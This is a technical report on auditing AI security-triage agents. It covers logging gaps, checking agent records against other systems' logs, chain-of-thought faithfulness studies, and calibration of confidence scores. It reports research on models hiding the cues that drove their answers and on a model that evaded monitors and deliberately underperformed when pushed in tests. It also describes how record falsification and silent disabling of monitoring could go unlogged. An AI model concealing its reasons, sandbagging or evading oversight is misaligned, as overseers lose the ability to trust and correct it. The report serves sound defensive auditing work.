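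Korman quotes Microsoft as first saying that it would not assign a CVE number, an identifier in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, because customers did not need to install anything. Microsoft later added that it had rated the flaw "important" rather than "critical". Korman says the company told him on 14 August that it had no plans to notify customers.

The notification matters because a repair does not fill in the entries missing from earlier months. A company that searches its log from the spring of 2025 and finds no record of Copilot opening a file cannot tell whether Copilot left the file alone or opened it without logging the access. An integrity check would not help, because nobody altered the log. An AI agent searching the same log for signs of data theft would also find nothing, and might count that as evidence that an alert was harmless.

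A second gap concerned changes to agents themselves. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Knowles, 2026) reports that Microsoft's tool for building agents failed to log four kinds of administrative change from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025, although Microsoft's documentation listed them as logged. The tool did not record changes to who could use an agent, whether users had to sign in, or whether the agent's conversations went into a separate monitoring log. It also did not record when a new version went live. Someone with editing rights could have opened an agent to anonymous users and switched off the monitoring without leaving a record of either change.

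Knowles's employer, the monitoring company Datadog, reported the gap on 2 September, and Microsoft fixed it by 5 October. In November, Datadog found that two of the four kinds of change were again missing from the log. Entries for them were still appearing inconsistently when Knowles published her account on 10 March 2026, although Microsoft's engineers said they could not reproduce the problem. One successful test of a log is weak evidence that it will stay complete. A SOC can make a harmless change of each kind at regular intervals and check whether the expected entry appears.

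The two gaps differ in what could be learned from other records. For Copilot Studio, separate sign-in and activity logs still showed who had been using the tool, but not what they had changed. For Copilot, Korman explains that a file opened through the assistant is logged as a Copilot event, not as the file store's ordinary access event. He considers this correct because the user did not open the file directly, but it meant that when the Copilot event lacked the file name, there was no ordinary access event to supply it.

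### Checking the agent against the systems it calls

An entry written by the system that an agent calls is stronger evidence than the agent's own entry about the call. The agent or its harness can omit or invent a search in its own record, but it cannot do so in the mail system's log unless it also controls that log. In the Lisbon case, a reviewer could make these comparisons:

| The agent's record | A record from another system | What remains uncertain |
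|---|---|---|
| Two successful sign-ins | The identity system's sign-in log | Whether the employee or an intruder signed in |
| The Singapore address is on the VPN list | The VPN server's own connection log | Who was using the connection |
| The same registered laptop both times | The device register's log of the query and its result | Whether an intruder controlled the laptop |
| No new mailbox rules | The mail system's log of the search and of rule changes | Whether older rules were harmful |
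| Alert closed at 09:44 | The alert queue's log | Why the agent closed it |
| "Benign", 92%, with a rationale | The model provider's copy of the reply, if it keeps one | Whether the rationale and the number are right |

The VPN server's log is the most useful addition. If the employee connected through the Singapore server, its log should show a connection from the laptop at 09:41. Checking for that connection tests the conclusion itself and does not depend on the VPN list being current.

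The reviewer has to compare the records in both directions. A mailbox search that appears only in the agent's record may have been invented, and one that appears only in the mail system's log was left out of the agent's record. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026) proposes a similar comparison between an agent's records and the changes it made, but this misses actions that only read data, such as all four tool calls in the Lisbon case. The systems involved would therefore have to log searches as well as changes.

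The agent also needs an account that no one else uses. In a hypothetical case from Zhao, an agent's signed log records three emails with attachments, while the mail gateway shows four from the same account. The log passes every integrity check. Because people may also have used the account, the auditor cannot tell whether the agent sent the fourth.

Dai and colleagues tested this approach by keeping a second record, outside the harness's control, of its traffic with the model and the programs it started. Comparing the two records exposed all 28 falsifications that had passed the hash-chain check. In a later test, with the comparison rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The rules had flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records in the preceding test, before the researchers added more exemptions for text that a harness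 legitimately writes itself.

Where the second record is made also matters. In one experiment, Dai and colleagues changed the result of a failed software test to a pass before it reached either the model or the harness's record. The log of messages to the model therefore contained the same false pass. Only the test program's own log showed the failure, and it did so in all 11 runs where the test had failed. A faulty connector between the agent and the mail system could likewise change "one new rule" to "none". To catch this, the SOC would need the mail system's record of the result it returned, not just of the query.

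Independence also depends on who controls the logs. If one company supplies the agent, the identity system, the mail system and the alert queue, the customer can check the agent's record against the other systems' logs but still relies on that company for all of them. Similarly, if a SOC controls both sets of records, an outsider has to rely on the SOC. Dai and colleagues addressed this problem by retrieving the model provider's copies of 708 model calls, all of which exactly matched their own second record.

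A second record takes up storage, reduces privacy and adds work. In Dai and colleagues' tests, it had to be at least 1.08 times the size of the record it checked, and the version they stored was 2.78 times the size. A full copy would also duplicate the private data in the Lisbon record. Zhao therefore advises keeping only the fields that the check requires, with limits on access and retention. A smaller version could hold the time, the agent's account, the query and a short result for each tool call. At four calls per alert, 3,000 alerts a day would add 12,000 short entries. Someone would also have to update the comparison rules as products change and investigate each mismatch, including those caused by a clock error or a lost log.

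## Whether the recorded reasons are the real ones

A reviewer can check nearly every entry in the Lisbon record against another system's log, but not the rationale. The model provider's copy of the reply can confirm that the agent wrote "VPN address, usual laptop, second factor passed, no new mail rules". No log shows whether the agent judged the sign-in benign because of those four facts.

### Evidence, reasons and causes

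The evidence for a verdict is what the agent found, the stated reasons are what it wrote down, and the causes are whatever actually led the model to output "benign" rather than "malicious".

Suppose the alert queue also showed the agent a note saying "VPN again, closed", which an analyst had left on a similar alert the week before. The agent might have followed the note and returned "benign" whatever its searches found. Its rationale would still be accurate, because the address was on the VPN list and the laptop was the usual one, and checking it against other systems' logs would reveal no discrepancy.

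| | In the Lisbon case | How a reviewer can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The results of the four searches | Compare them with the logs of the systems searched |
| Stated reasons | "VPN address, usual laptop, second factor passed, no new mail rules" | Compare them with the evidence |
| Causes | The VPN match, the analyst's note, both, or something else | Change one of them and rerun the agent |

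The cause of an agent's action may not be evidence for it. Wang and colleagues point out that a false entry in the agent's memory can trigger an action without justifying it.

Faithfulness is the degree to which the reasons in a rationale are the ones that produced the verdict. It matters because people use rationales to predict what an agent will do next. A SOC manager who reads the Lisbon rationale would expect the agent to escalate a sign-in from an address not on the VPN list. But if the note was the real cause, the agent would close that alert too.

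An agent can accurately report its reasons and still be wrong. Query, a company that sells AI agents for security investigations, describes a mistake by its own product in *If Your AI Can’t Prove How It Got There*, an undated marketing article. The agent reported with high confidence that more than 600 alerts came from an intrusion by APT28, a hacking group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence. All 53 detections that pointed to APT28 were real entries, but the platform they came from had already investigated them and resolved them as benign. The agent had dropped a filter on the alerts' status when it widened its search to 30 days. According to Query, a review of the exact queries and results caught the error before anyone acted. The agent may well have stated its real reasons, and a reviewer who read only those would have had no cause to doubt them.

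### Planting a cue to test faithfulness

A model's causes are hard to observe, so researchers supply one themselves and check whether the model mentions it. Most of these experiments use reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Researchers call this working a chain of thought, and it is separate from the rationale in the final answer. The test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer.
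2. Ask again with a cue that points to a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor believes the answer is C."
3. If the model switches to C, count the cue as the cause of the switch.
4. Check whether the reasoning text mentions the cue.

The faithfulness rate is the number of cases in which the text mentions the cue, divided by the number in which the cue changed the answer.

The best-known version is *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), by Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they put six types of cue into questions from two standard sets, one on general academic subjects and one on graduate-level science. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue in 25% of the cases where the cue had changed its answer, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The texts that left out the cue tended to be longer than those that mentioned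 it, so length is not a sign of candour. When further training taught a model to exploit cues for reward, the model mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models. A cue changed the answer in 10,276 of 41,832 runs. The reasoning text mentioned the cue in 69.7% of the runs where the answer changed. That rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not consistently mention the cue more often.

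How often the models mentioned a cue also depended on its type. They mentioned improper cues, such as a stolen answer key, most often (79.4%). They mentioned the professor's opinion in 53.9% of cases, and a claim that they had given the same answer before in only 35.5%. In a SOC, the close equivalents of the last two are a senior analyst's comment on an alert and a record that the agent closed a similar alert last week.

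These percentages depend heavily on how researchers decide that a text "mentions" a cue. Young also scored the same responses using a keyword search followed by a panel of three language models, which raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6% and the rate for the professor's opinion from 53.9% to 97.3%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% by the stricter method, nearly twice the figure from Anthropic's study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit cues, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of a mention. The experiments show that models often fail to mention a cue that influenced them, but they don't establish how often a given agent will do so.

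Where a model mentions the cue matters more for an audit trail. In a keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts in Young's study mentioned the cue, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suspects that models suppress the mention in their answers, though the answers may simply be too short to include it. Either way, someone who reads only the answer does not learn of the cue.

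Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested the explanations that users see. They gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 medical exam questions with a one-line hint that named a wrong option. The models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, while the other two models' explanations almost never did. None of these experiments involved security alerts, and an agent that gathers evidence through several searches may behave differently from a model answering an exam question.

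### Informative text or plausible story

Some researchers conclude from such results that reasoning text is a plausible story that can mislead people who rely on it. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) challenges the common assumption that this text explains how a model works. It reports that of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought, 244 treated them as a way to interpret the model. The share was 38% among papers on medical AI and 63% among those on autonomous systems, although both samples were small.

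Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the planted-cue test counts incomplete accounts as unfaithful. A model's computation involves a very large number of simultaneous operations, so any short text about it has to leave things out. They tested three small models and generated 128 responses to each question. With the professor cue, the chance that at least one of 16 responses mentioned it was close to 90% for one model but below 50% for the other two. When the cue was hidden in metadata or in marks beside the answers, generating more responses did little to raise that chance.

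They also substituted three dots for reasoning texts that had left out the cue. In many settings, this changed more than 20% of the answers, so those texts had contributed to the answers even without mentioning the cue. This is good evidence against dismissing reasoning text altogether. It is less reassuring for an auditor, because a SOC's record contains one response rather than 16, and in the Lisbon case that response could omit the analyst's note.

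METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, provides the strongest evidence that reasoning text is useful. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), it argues that people should treat the text as a scratchpad, not a report. A model hardly needs a scratchpad to follow the hint "the answer is C", but if a task is too complex to do without one, the working has to appear somewhere in the text.

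To test this, METR replaced the multiple-choice questions with maths problems that the models could not solve or easily guess the answers to. It wrote 131 clues to the answers, some obvious and others that took several steps to work out. In 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without written reasoning, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue. METR also had another model read the reasoning without seeing the clue. That model correctly identified 99.3% of the runs in which a clue had been used and 96.2% of those in which it had not.

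METR's standard was more lenient than Anthropic's. A text passed if it showed every major step from the clue to the answer, even if it gave a false source for the clue. In one of METR's illustrations, the text attributes the calculation to a dream. Under the stricter standard, which required the text to disclose that the model used the clue, models were not reliably faithful even when the clue was complex. METR had also written special instructions to make the models use the clues, which may have made them mention the clues more often.

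The disagreement is partly about what the reasoning text is for. Someone monitoring an agent for sabotage needs the text to contain signs of it, and METR's results are encouraging on that point. A reviewer who has to explain why the agent closed an alert needs the text to include whatever decided the outcome, and the planted-cue results show that it often does not. The difficulty of the case also matters. A model could probably go from "the address is on the VPN list" to "benign" without any written reasoning, but it could hardly reconstruct a month-long intrusion across 50 machines that way. If METR is right, reasoning text is least informative for simple alerts, which are also the ones an agent is most likely to close alone.

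Reading a model's reasoning text may be less useful with newer models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026) reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it is harder to detect what Astra is doing from its chain of thought. Astra can control its reasoning text better and is less likely to write down incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation as calling the decrease "substantial".

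OpenAI adds that these findings come mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, and Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. The company still concludes that auditors need methods that do not depend on the chain of thought.

Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers of the network several times and so can do more work before writing anything. According to Fortune (2026), several outside safety experts worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies extending the technique until models' reasoning becomes completely opaque. METR's argument depends on models needing written text for difficult tasks, and looped designs could reduce that need.

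### What the provider lets a customer record

Most of the favourable evidence comes from raw reasoning text, which customers of the leading closed models do not receive. The providers' documentation describes the following access:

| Models | Raw reasoning | What the customer can read |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and other recent Claude models | Never | Nothing by default, or a summary on request |
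| Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier | Not in current documentation | A summary by default |
| OpenAI's reasoning models, including GPT-6.2 Astra | Not through its programming interface | The final answer; for some models, a summary |
| OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models | Yes | The full text |

According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a different model writes the summary. The response also includes an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the customer's software sends back so that the model can continue a task. A SOC could store this copy, but only Anthropic could decrypt it. Several recent Claude models may also refuse to repeat their reasoning in the answer. Access used to be wider. Anthropic wrote in an older guide, *Extended thinking*, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning and that customers who needed the full text from Claude 4 models could contact the sales team.

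OpenAI likewise returns the reasoning text only in a form that customers cannot read. Its older guide, *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, describes summaries for models such as o3 and o4-mini, and gives safety as the reason for withholding the rest. The summaries could also be missing. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a reply about the company's internal findings called this expected behaviour for o3 under some conditions, particularly when a request included tools, and added that OpenAI had improved the summaries for GPT-5 models. Agents that investigate alerts depend on tools, so a SOC should check that its records contain the summaries it requested.

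A SOC that uses a closed model can therefore usually record the rationale and perhaps a summary by another model. Anthropic writes that its summaries keep the key ideas, but an auditor without the original cannot check whether a summary left out the analyst's note. If the SOC buys a finished agent from a security vendor, the vendor may shorten the text again before it reaches the analyst's screen. The heading "reasoning" in such a product could refer to any of these texts, so a buyer should ask which one.

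Open-weight models don't have this restriction. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI says developers get the full reasoning text from these models for analysis and safety research. It advises against showing the text to end users because it may contain harmful content or reveal confidential instructions. A SOC that runs such a model could keep the raw text in a restricted part of the audit trail. In Young's results for GPT-OSS-120B, the reasoning text usually mentioned the cues but the final answers never did, which suggests that the raw text is worth keeping.

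### Rerunning the case with different evidence

A SOC can test a rationale without access to any reasoning text. It can change the evidence the agent cited, rerun the case and check whether the verdict changes.

Afolabi and colleagues asked each model to answer their medical questions and give up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the question. They then blacked out one quoted passage at a time and asked again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer.

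The researchers consider this likely evidence of unfaithful explanations, but not proof. For example, one question describes a baby with silver hair, light skin, repeated infections and unusual white blood cells. A model that used all four signs might still reach the same diagnosis from three. Removing one passage at a time can't detect this kind of redundancy, so the 10% is a lower bound on how much the cited passages mattered.

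For the Lisbon case, the SOC would give the agent the recorded search results instead of live access, and proceed as follows:

1. Run the unchanged case 20 times to see how often the agent returns "benign".
2. Remove one cited result, such as the VPN match, and run the case another 20 times.
3. Reverse the result, so that the search returns "no match", and run it again.
4. Do the same with anything else the agent saw but did not cite, such as the analyst's note.
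5. Change two or more items together.

The last step is necessary because one item can hide the effect of another. These invented results show how:

| | Note present | Note removed |
|---|---|---|
| VPN search returns "match" | 19 of 20 benign | 18 of 20 benign |
| VPN search returns "no match" | 17 of 20 benign | 3 of 20 benign |

The count would fall from 19 to 17 if the SOC reversed only the VPN result, which could easily be chance, and to 18 if it removed only the note. Either test alone would suggest that the item it changed made no difference. The bottom row shows that the VPN match matters a great deal when there is no note, and that the note is enough to close the alert when there is no match. The agent cited only the match in its rationale. With the note in the queue, it would usually close an alert about a sign-in from an unknown address in Singapore, which is what an intruder's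 sign-in would look like.

If the verdict clearly changes, it depends on the altered item, at least for this case and this version of the model. The change does not show that the item justifies the verdict or that the rationale is complete. The agent may also be reacting to the alteration itself. Afolabi and colleagues could not rule out that the blacked-out passages affected the models. The problem could be worse in security, where a gap in a log may be a sign of tampering, so the SOC should replace a result with another that the tool could have returned.

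If the verdict does not change, the remaining evidence may be sufficient, the agent may be relying on something it did not cite, or it may return "benign" for nearly every alert of this type. To narrow down these possibilities, the SOC can reverse all four results at once, so that the sign-in comes from an unknown address and laptop, without the phone code, and a new rule forwards the employee's mail. An agent that still returns "benign" is not basing its verdict on the evidence in its rationale.

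Even a clear result shows only how the agent tends to behave, and the original run may have been an exception. The test also takes time. Testing every combination of four results, each left as recorded or reversed, requires 16 versions of the case. At 20 runs per version, that is 320 runs, which would take more than five hours if run one after another at a minute each. A SOC could not do this for every alert, but it could test a sample of each type of alert that its agent closes on its own and repeat the test whenever the model or its instructions change.

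## What a confidence score measures

Rerunning the Lisbon case tests the reasons for the verdict. The record also contains the number 92%, whose meaning is not obvious because security products display several different quantities as a percentage or a word such as "high".

### Four quantities that look alike

| Quantity | Question it answers | In the Lisbon case |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How much harm would follow if the alert were real? | Medium: an intruder could read one employee's mail |
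| Likelihood | How probable is an attack? | 8% |
| Confidence in the verdict | How probable is it that "benign" is right? | 92% |
| Strength of the evidence | How much evidence is there, and how good is it? | Four searches succeeded, but one relied on a list from Friday |

Severity depends on what an attacker could reach. If the account belonged to an administrator, severity would rise, but the other three quantities could stay the same.

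The likelihood of an attack is easy to confuse with confidence in the verdict because, with only two possible verdicts, either number can be calculated from the other once the verdict is known. "Benign, 92%" means an 8% chance of an attack, while "malicious, 92%" means a 92% chance. An analyst who sorts the queue by confidence would therefore find the alerts the agent rates most dangerous mixed with those it rates most harmless.

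The strength of the evidence can differ even when the other three are equal. Suppose a second agent's searches all fail, but it returns "benign, 92%" because 92 of the last 100 impossible-travel alerts were harmless. Over many alerts, the two agents might be right equally often. But the second has no information about this employee, so one successful search could change its estimate a lot, whereas the first has already made the obvious searches.

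*Analytic Standards* (ICD 203, 2015), a directive from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires intelligence analysts to distinguish the likelihood of an event from their confidence in the basis for that judgement. Likelihood has seven bands, from "almost no chance" (1–5%) through "roughly even chance" (45–55%) to "almost certain" (95–99%). Confidence can rest on the logic and evidence behind the judgement, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on the analyst's understanding of the topic. A separate standard covers how analysts describe their sources, which may be old, incomplete or deliberately deceptive.

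Under the directive, analysts must not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. Senior readers were confused when assessments did so, according to a research paper from the National Intelligence University. An analyst following the directive might write about the Lisbon case: "An attack is very unlikely. Our confidence in this assessment is moderate, because the VPN list dates from Friday." In the directive, "confidence" means something close to the strength of the evidence, but in a product that displays "92% confidence", the word may refer to a probability.

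Software for exchanging threat data merges the two. OASIS's *STIX Version 2.1 Errata 01* (2025), the current text of a widely used standard, has a single confidence field from 0 to 100 for how sure the creator is that the data are correct. An appendix contains tables for converting the number to other scales, which software must use when it displays those scales. They convert 92 as follows:

| Scale | What 92 becomes | Range with the same label |
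|---|---|---|
| None, low, medium, high | High | 70–100 |
| 0 to 10 | 9 | 85–94 |
| Admiralty credibility | Confirmed by other sources | 80–100 |
| ICD 203 terms | Almost certain | 90–100 |

Two of these conversions change the meaning. In ICD 203, 92% is "very likely", because "almost certain" starts at 95%. The third row labels the information as confirmed by other sources even if its creator was very sure of it but had only one source.

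The Admiralty Code is a military scheme that grades the reliability of a source separately from the credibility of its information. In a 2016 mailing-list discussion about STIX, Dave Cridland doubted that anyone could map the code to a single confidence score. Keirstead (2016), a product architect at IBM, replied that STIX would obviously need further measures, such as credibility and relevance, but that the group had to work on one at a time. The threat-intelligence platform described in OpenCTI's *Reliability and Confidence* keeps the two grades apart by displaying them in separate fields.

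Conversion also loses detail. According to EclecticIQ's *STIX 2.1 Common Properties*, the company's product reduces an imported score to none, low, medium or high, and exports "high" as 85, so scores of 92 and 71 both become 85. A score that looks precise may therefore come from a conversion table, and an auditor who wants to compare scores with outcomes needs the original.

### How software produces the number

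There are at least six ways to arrive at a figure like 92%:

| Source of the score | How it works | Cost | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier probability | A trained classifier turns features of the alert into a probability of attack | Labelled examples for training, then almost nothing per alert | Raw probabilities that are too high or too low, especially on unfamiliar alerts |
| Token probability | Software averages the probabilities the language model gave to the pieces of text it wrote | Almost nothing, if the provider releases the probabilities | High values for predictable wording, whether or not it is true |
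| Stated number | The model writes "92%" in its answer | A few extra words | Numbers that are too high and similar for right and wrong verdicts |
| Agreement across runs | Software counts how many repeated runs reach the same verdict | 20 runs cost about 20 times as much as one | High agreement on an error that all the runs share |
| Second model's rating | Another model reviews the case and rates the verdict | At least one more run | A plausible but wrong account that persuades both models |
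| Evidence rule | Fixed rules award points for each finding | Almost nothing to run, but people must choose and update the weights | Points that count overlapping evidence twice and are not probabilities |

In the Lisbon case, a rule that awards 23 points for each reassuring search would also produce 92. But an intruder who controls the employee's laptop could pass all three checks on the password, VPN address and device, so those results are much weaker evidence than three independent ones. The advantage of a rule is that anyone can recalculate the score. For example, CISA's *AIS Scoring Framework Used for Indicator Enrichment* publishes the algorithm the US cybersecurity agency uses to score shared threat data.

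Agreement has a similar problem when the runs rely on the same evidence. If 19 of 20 reruns return "benign", the score is 95%, but all 20 may have read the same outdated VPN list. Using different models does not necessarily help. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked three leading models to predict whether agents would complete programming tasks. Before the agents started, all three models made the same prediction for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

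In the same experiment, a second rating from an ordinary review of a finished task cost $0.23 on average. A review in which the model had to look for bugs before giving its estimate took nearly twice as many steps and cost $0.52. At those prices, reviewing 3,000 alerts would cost $690 a day with ordinary reviews or $1,560 with bug-finding reviews, although reviewing an alert may be cheaper than reviewing a program.

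### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score has two separate qualities, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the stated confidence matches the observed share of correct verdicts. If a score is well calibrated, about 90% of the verdicts stated at 90% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well the score separates right verdicts from wrong ones.

Suppose a SOC checks 100 of its agent's verdicts and finds that 82 were right:

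| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Right | Observed share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80 | 68 | 85% | 0.10 too high |
| 60% | 20 | 14 | 70% | 0.10 too low |

The **expected calibration error** (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of verdicts in each group:

ECE = sum over groups of (n_b / N) × |observed share − average stated confidence|

Here n_b is the number of verdicts in a group and N is the total number of verdicts. In the example, the ECE is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.10, where a perfect score would be zero. When scores take many values, researchers sort them into groups, often ten of equal width, and the ECE depends partly on where they set the boundaries.

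The **Brier score** is the average squared distance between each stated confidence and what happened:

Brier = (1 / N) × sum of (c_i − y_i)²

c_i is the stated confidence for verdict i, and y_i is 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong. A right verdict at 95% adds only 0.0025, while a wrong one adds 0.9025. The total for the example is:

68 × 0.0025 + 12 × 0.9025 + 14 × 0.16 + 6 × 0.36 = 15.4

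Dividing by 100 gives a Brier score of 0.154, and lower is better. The expected score is lowest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. If that chance is p and the stated confidence is c, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (c − p)². With a true chance of 70%, stating 70% gives 0.21 on average, and stating 95% gives 0.27.

The third measure, **AUROC**, covers only discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

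AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ × P(c_right = c_wrong)

The example has 82 × 18 = 1,476 pairs of one right and one wrong verdict. The right verdict has the higher score in 68 × 6 = 408 pairs, and the scores tie in 68 × 12 + 14 × 6 = 900. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (408 + 450) / 1,476 = 0.58. The AUROC is 0.5 for a score with no information and 1 for a score that always ranks right verdicts above wrong ones.

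A comparison with two other agents shows why one measure is not enough. The first reaches the same verdicts, but the SOC has corrected its scores from 95% to 85% and from 60% to 70%. The second gives a score of 82% every time and is right 82 times.

| Agent | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| States 95% or 60% | 0.10 | 0.154 | 0.58 |
| Corrected to 85% or 70% | 0 | 0.144 | 0.58 |
| Always states 82% | 0 | 0.148 | 0.50 |

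The agent that always states 82% is perfectly calibrated and has a better Brier score than the original agent. But its score is useless for choosing which verdicts to check. An analyst with time to check 20 verdicts would find 3.6 of the 18 errors on average by picking at random, and 6 by picking the original agent's 20 low-scoring verdicts. The other 12 errors would remain among the verdicts stated at 95%.

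The correction brings the ECE to zero, but the AUROC stays at 0.58 because the order of the scores does not change. A vendor that reports only a low calibration error therefore has not shown that its score can help an analyst find the mistakes.

A hundred verdicts is also a small sample. An agent that was right 95% of the time would make about 4 errors in 80 verdicts, so 12 errors is strong evidence of overconfidence. But an agent that was right 60% of the time could easily get 14 out of 20 right, so the second half of the correction might be based on chance.

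### Measured calibration of agents

The most direct measurements of leading models come from programming, where tests show whether the work succeeded. Kaddour and colleagues gave 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software repairs, to agents built on three models. A second agent built on the same model then reviewed each repair and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Repairs that worked | Average estimate | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
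|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.55 |

Anyone who knew the success rates and gave them as the estimate for every task would have had Brier scores of 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20, much better than the reviewers' scores. The reviewers' estimates also barely separated good repairs from bad ones. With only 100 tasks, the uncertainty around the AUROC is large (0.46 to 0.70 for GPT-5.2-Codex), so the small advantages over 0.5 could be due to chance.

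Telling the reviewer to look for bugs first reduced the ECE to 0.30, 0.53 and 0.24. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line repair an 85% chance of working. The reviewer told to look for bugs noticed that another part of the program would still drop the new field and gave the repair a 25% chance, and the repair failed. For Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell further on failed repairs than on successful ones, though the difference could be due to chance. For GPT, they fell by about the same amount on both. Kaddour and colleagues found that a simple mathematical correction of GPT's original estimates reduced its ECE to 0.01, so the correction could provide everything the extra review had added.

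Claude's estimates of its chance of success were no more informative when made during the work. The average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which made Claude less overconfident. But the estimates fell almost equally for tasks that succeeded and tasks that failed, and the AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.52.

All three models now have successors, which may be better calibrated. Kaddour and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Barkan, Black and Sourbut that also found every model it tested to be overconfident on coding tasks.

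Calibration error depends heavily on how hard the tasks are. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) tested agents that used tools to answer questions. The agent's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.12 on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, and 0.66 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions. But the AUROC was similar on both, at 0.66 and 0.61. An agent that is nearly always sure looks well calibrated on easy tasks and badly calibrated on hard ones, even if it recognises its errors about equally well on both.

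Most alerts in a SOC are harmless, and many are easy to judge. An agent's calibration error could therefore be much lower there than in these programming tests, while its score remains almost as poor at identifying its mistakes. The SOC should evaluate the score separately for "benign" and "malicious" verdicts, because the many easy "benign" verdicts can make errors on the few real attacks hard to see in a combined result.

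Token probabilities performed about as well as stated confidence in the same tests. The average token probability in the agent's last step had an ECE of 0.10 and an AUROC of 0.70 on SimpleQA, and an ECE of 0.69 and an AUROC of 0.60 on Humanity's Last Exam.

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) tried to train a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, to give better confidence scores. The model acted in three text-based environments, two games and a simulated web shop, and stated at each step how likely it was to succeed in the end. Training rewarded it for stating probabilities that matched the outcomes.

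| Environment | AUROC before training | AUROC after training | AUROC from step number and output length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| TextWorld | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| WebShop | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

These results come from recorded runs. When Hathidara trained the agent while it played ALFWorld, its ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. Training therefore helps, but the last column shows that in two environments, a formula using only the step's position and the output's length predicted success better than the trained confidence did. A SOC evaluating a vendor's score could make a similar comparison by checking whether the number of tool calls predicts the agent's mistakes as well as the score does.

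Most of the trained agent's skill came from recognising which tasks it would fail. It was much worse at telling successful from failed attempts at the same task. Similarly, if a SOC pools phishing emails with identity alerts, the agent could achieve a high AUROC by giving higher confidence scores to the easier type, even if it cannot tell its correct phishing verdicts from its incorrect ones. Calculating AUROC separately for each type of alert would reveal this.

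Training also made the model's token probabilities worse at predicting success. Before training, they predicted it better than the model's stated confidence did. Afterwards, their AUROC was 0.40 in TextWorld and 0.43 in WebShop, below the chance level of 0.5, so the model tended to assign its wording higher probability when it was going to fail.

These agents wrote programs, answered questions and played games. In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) tested two ordinary classifiers, instead of agents, on security data. They used UNSW-NB15, a public collection of normal and attack traffic, and treated each network connection as an alert. They corrected one classifier's raw probabilities with an S-shaped curve and the other's with a more flexible curve that never falls. In simulated triage, which involved no analysts, raw probabilities led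 to more missed attacks than corrected ones. But the simulation also applied a much stricter escalation rule to the raw probabilities, so it does not isolate the benefit of calibration.

### Why early errors make the final score too high

An agent's final answer may follow correctly from what it has written so far and still be wrong, because an earlier step was wrong. Zhang and colleagues show this with a simple model. Suppose an investigation succeeds only if all T steps are right, and errors in the steps are independent. If p_t is the chance that step t is right, then

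P(success) = p_1 × p_2 × … × p_T ≤ p_T

If the agent has a 95% chance of getting each step right, a five-step investigation succeeds 77% of the time and a 20-step investigation 36% of the time. A score that covers only the last step is 95% in both cases.

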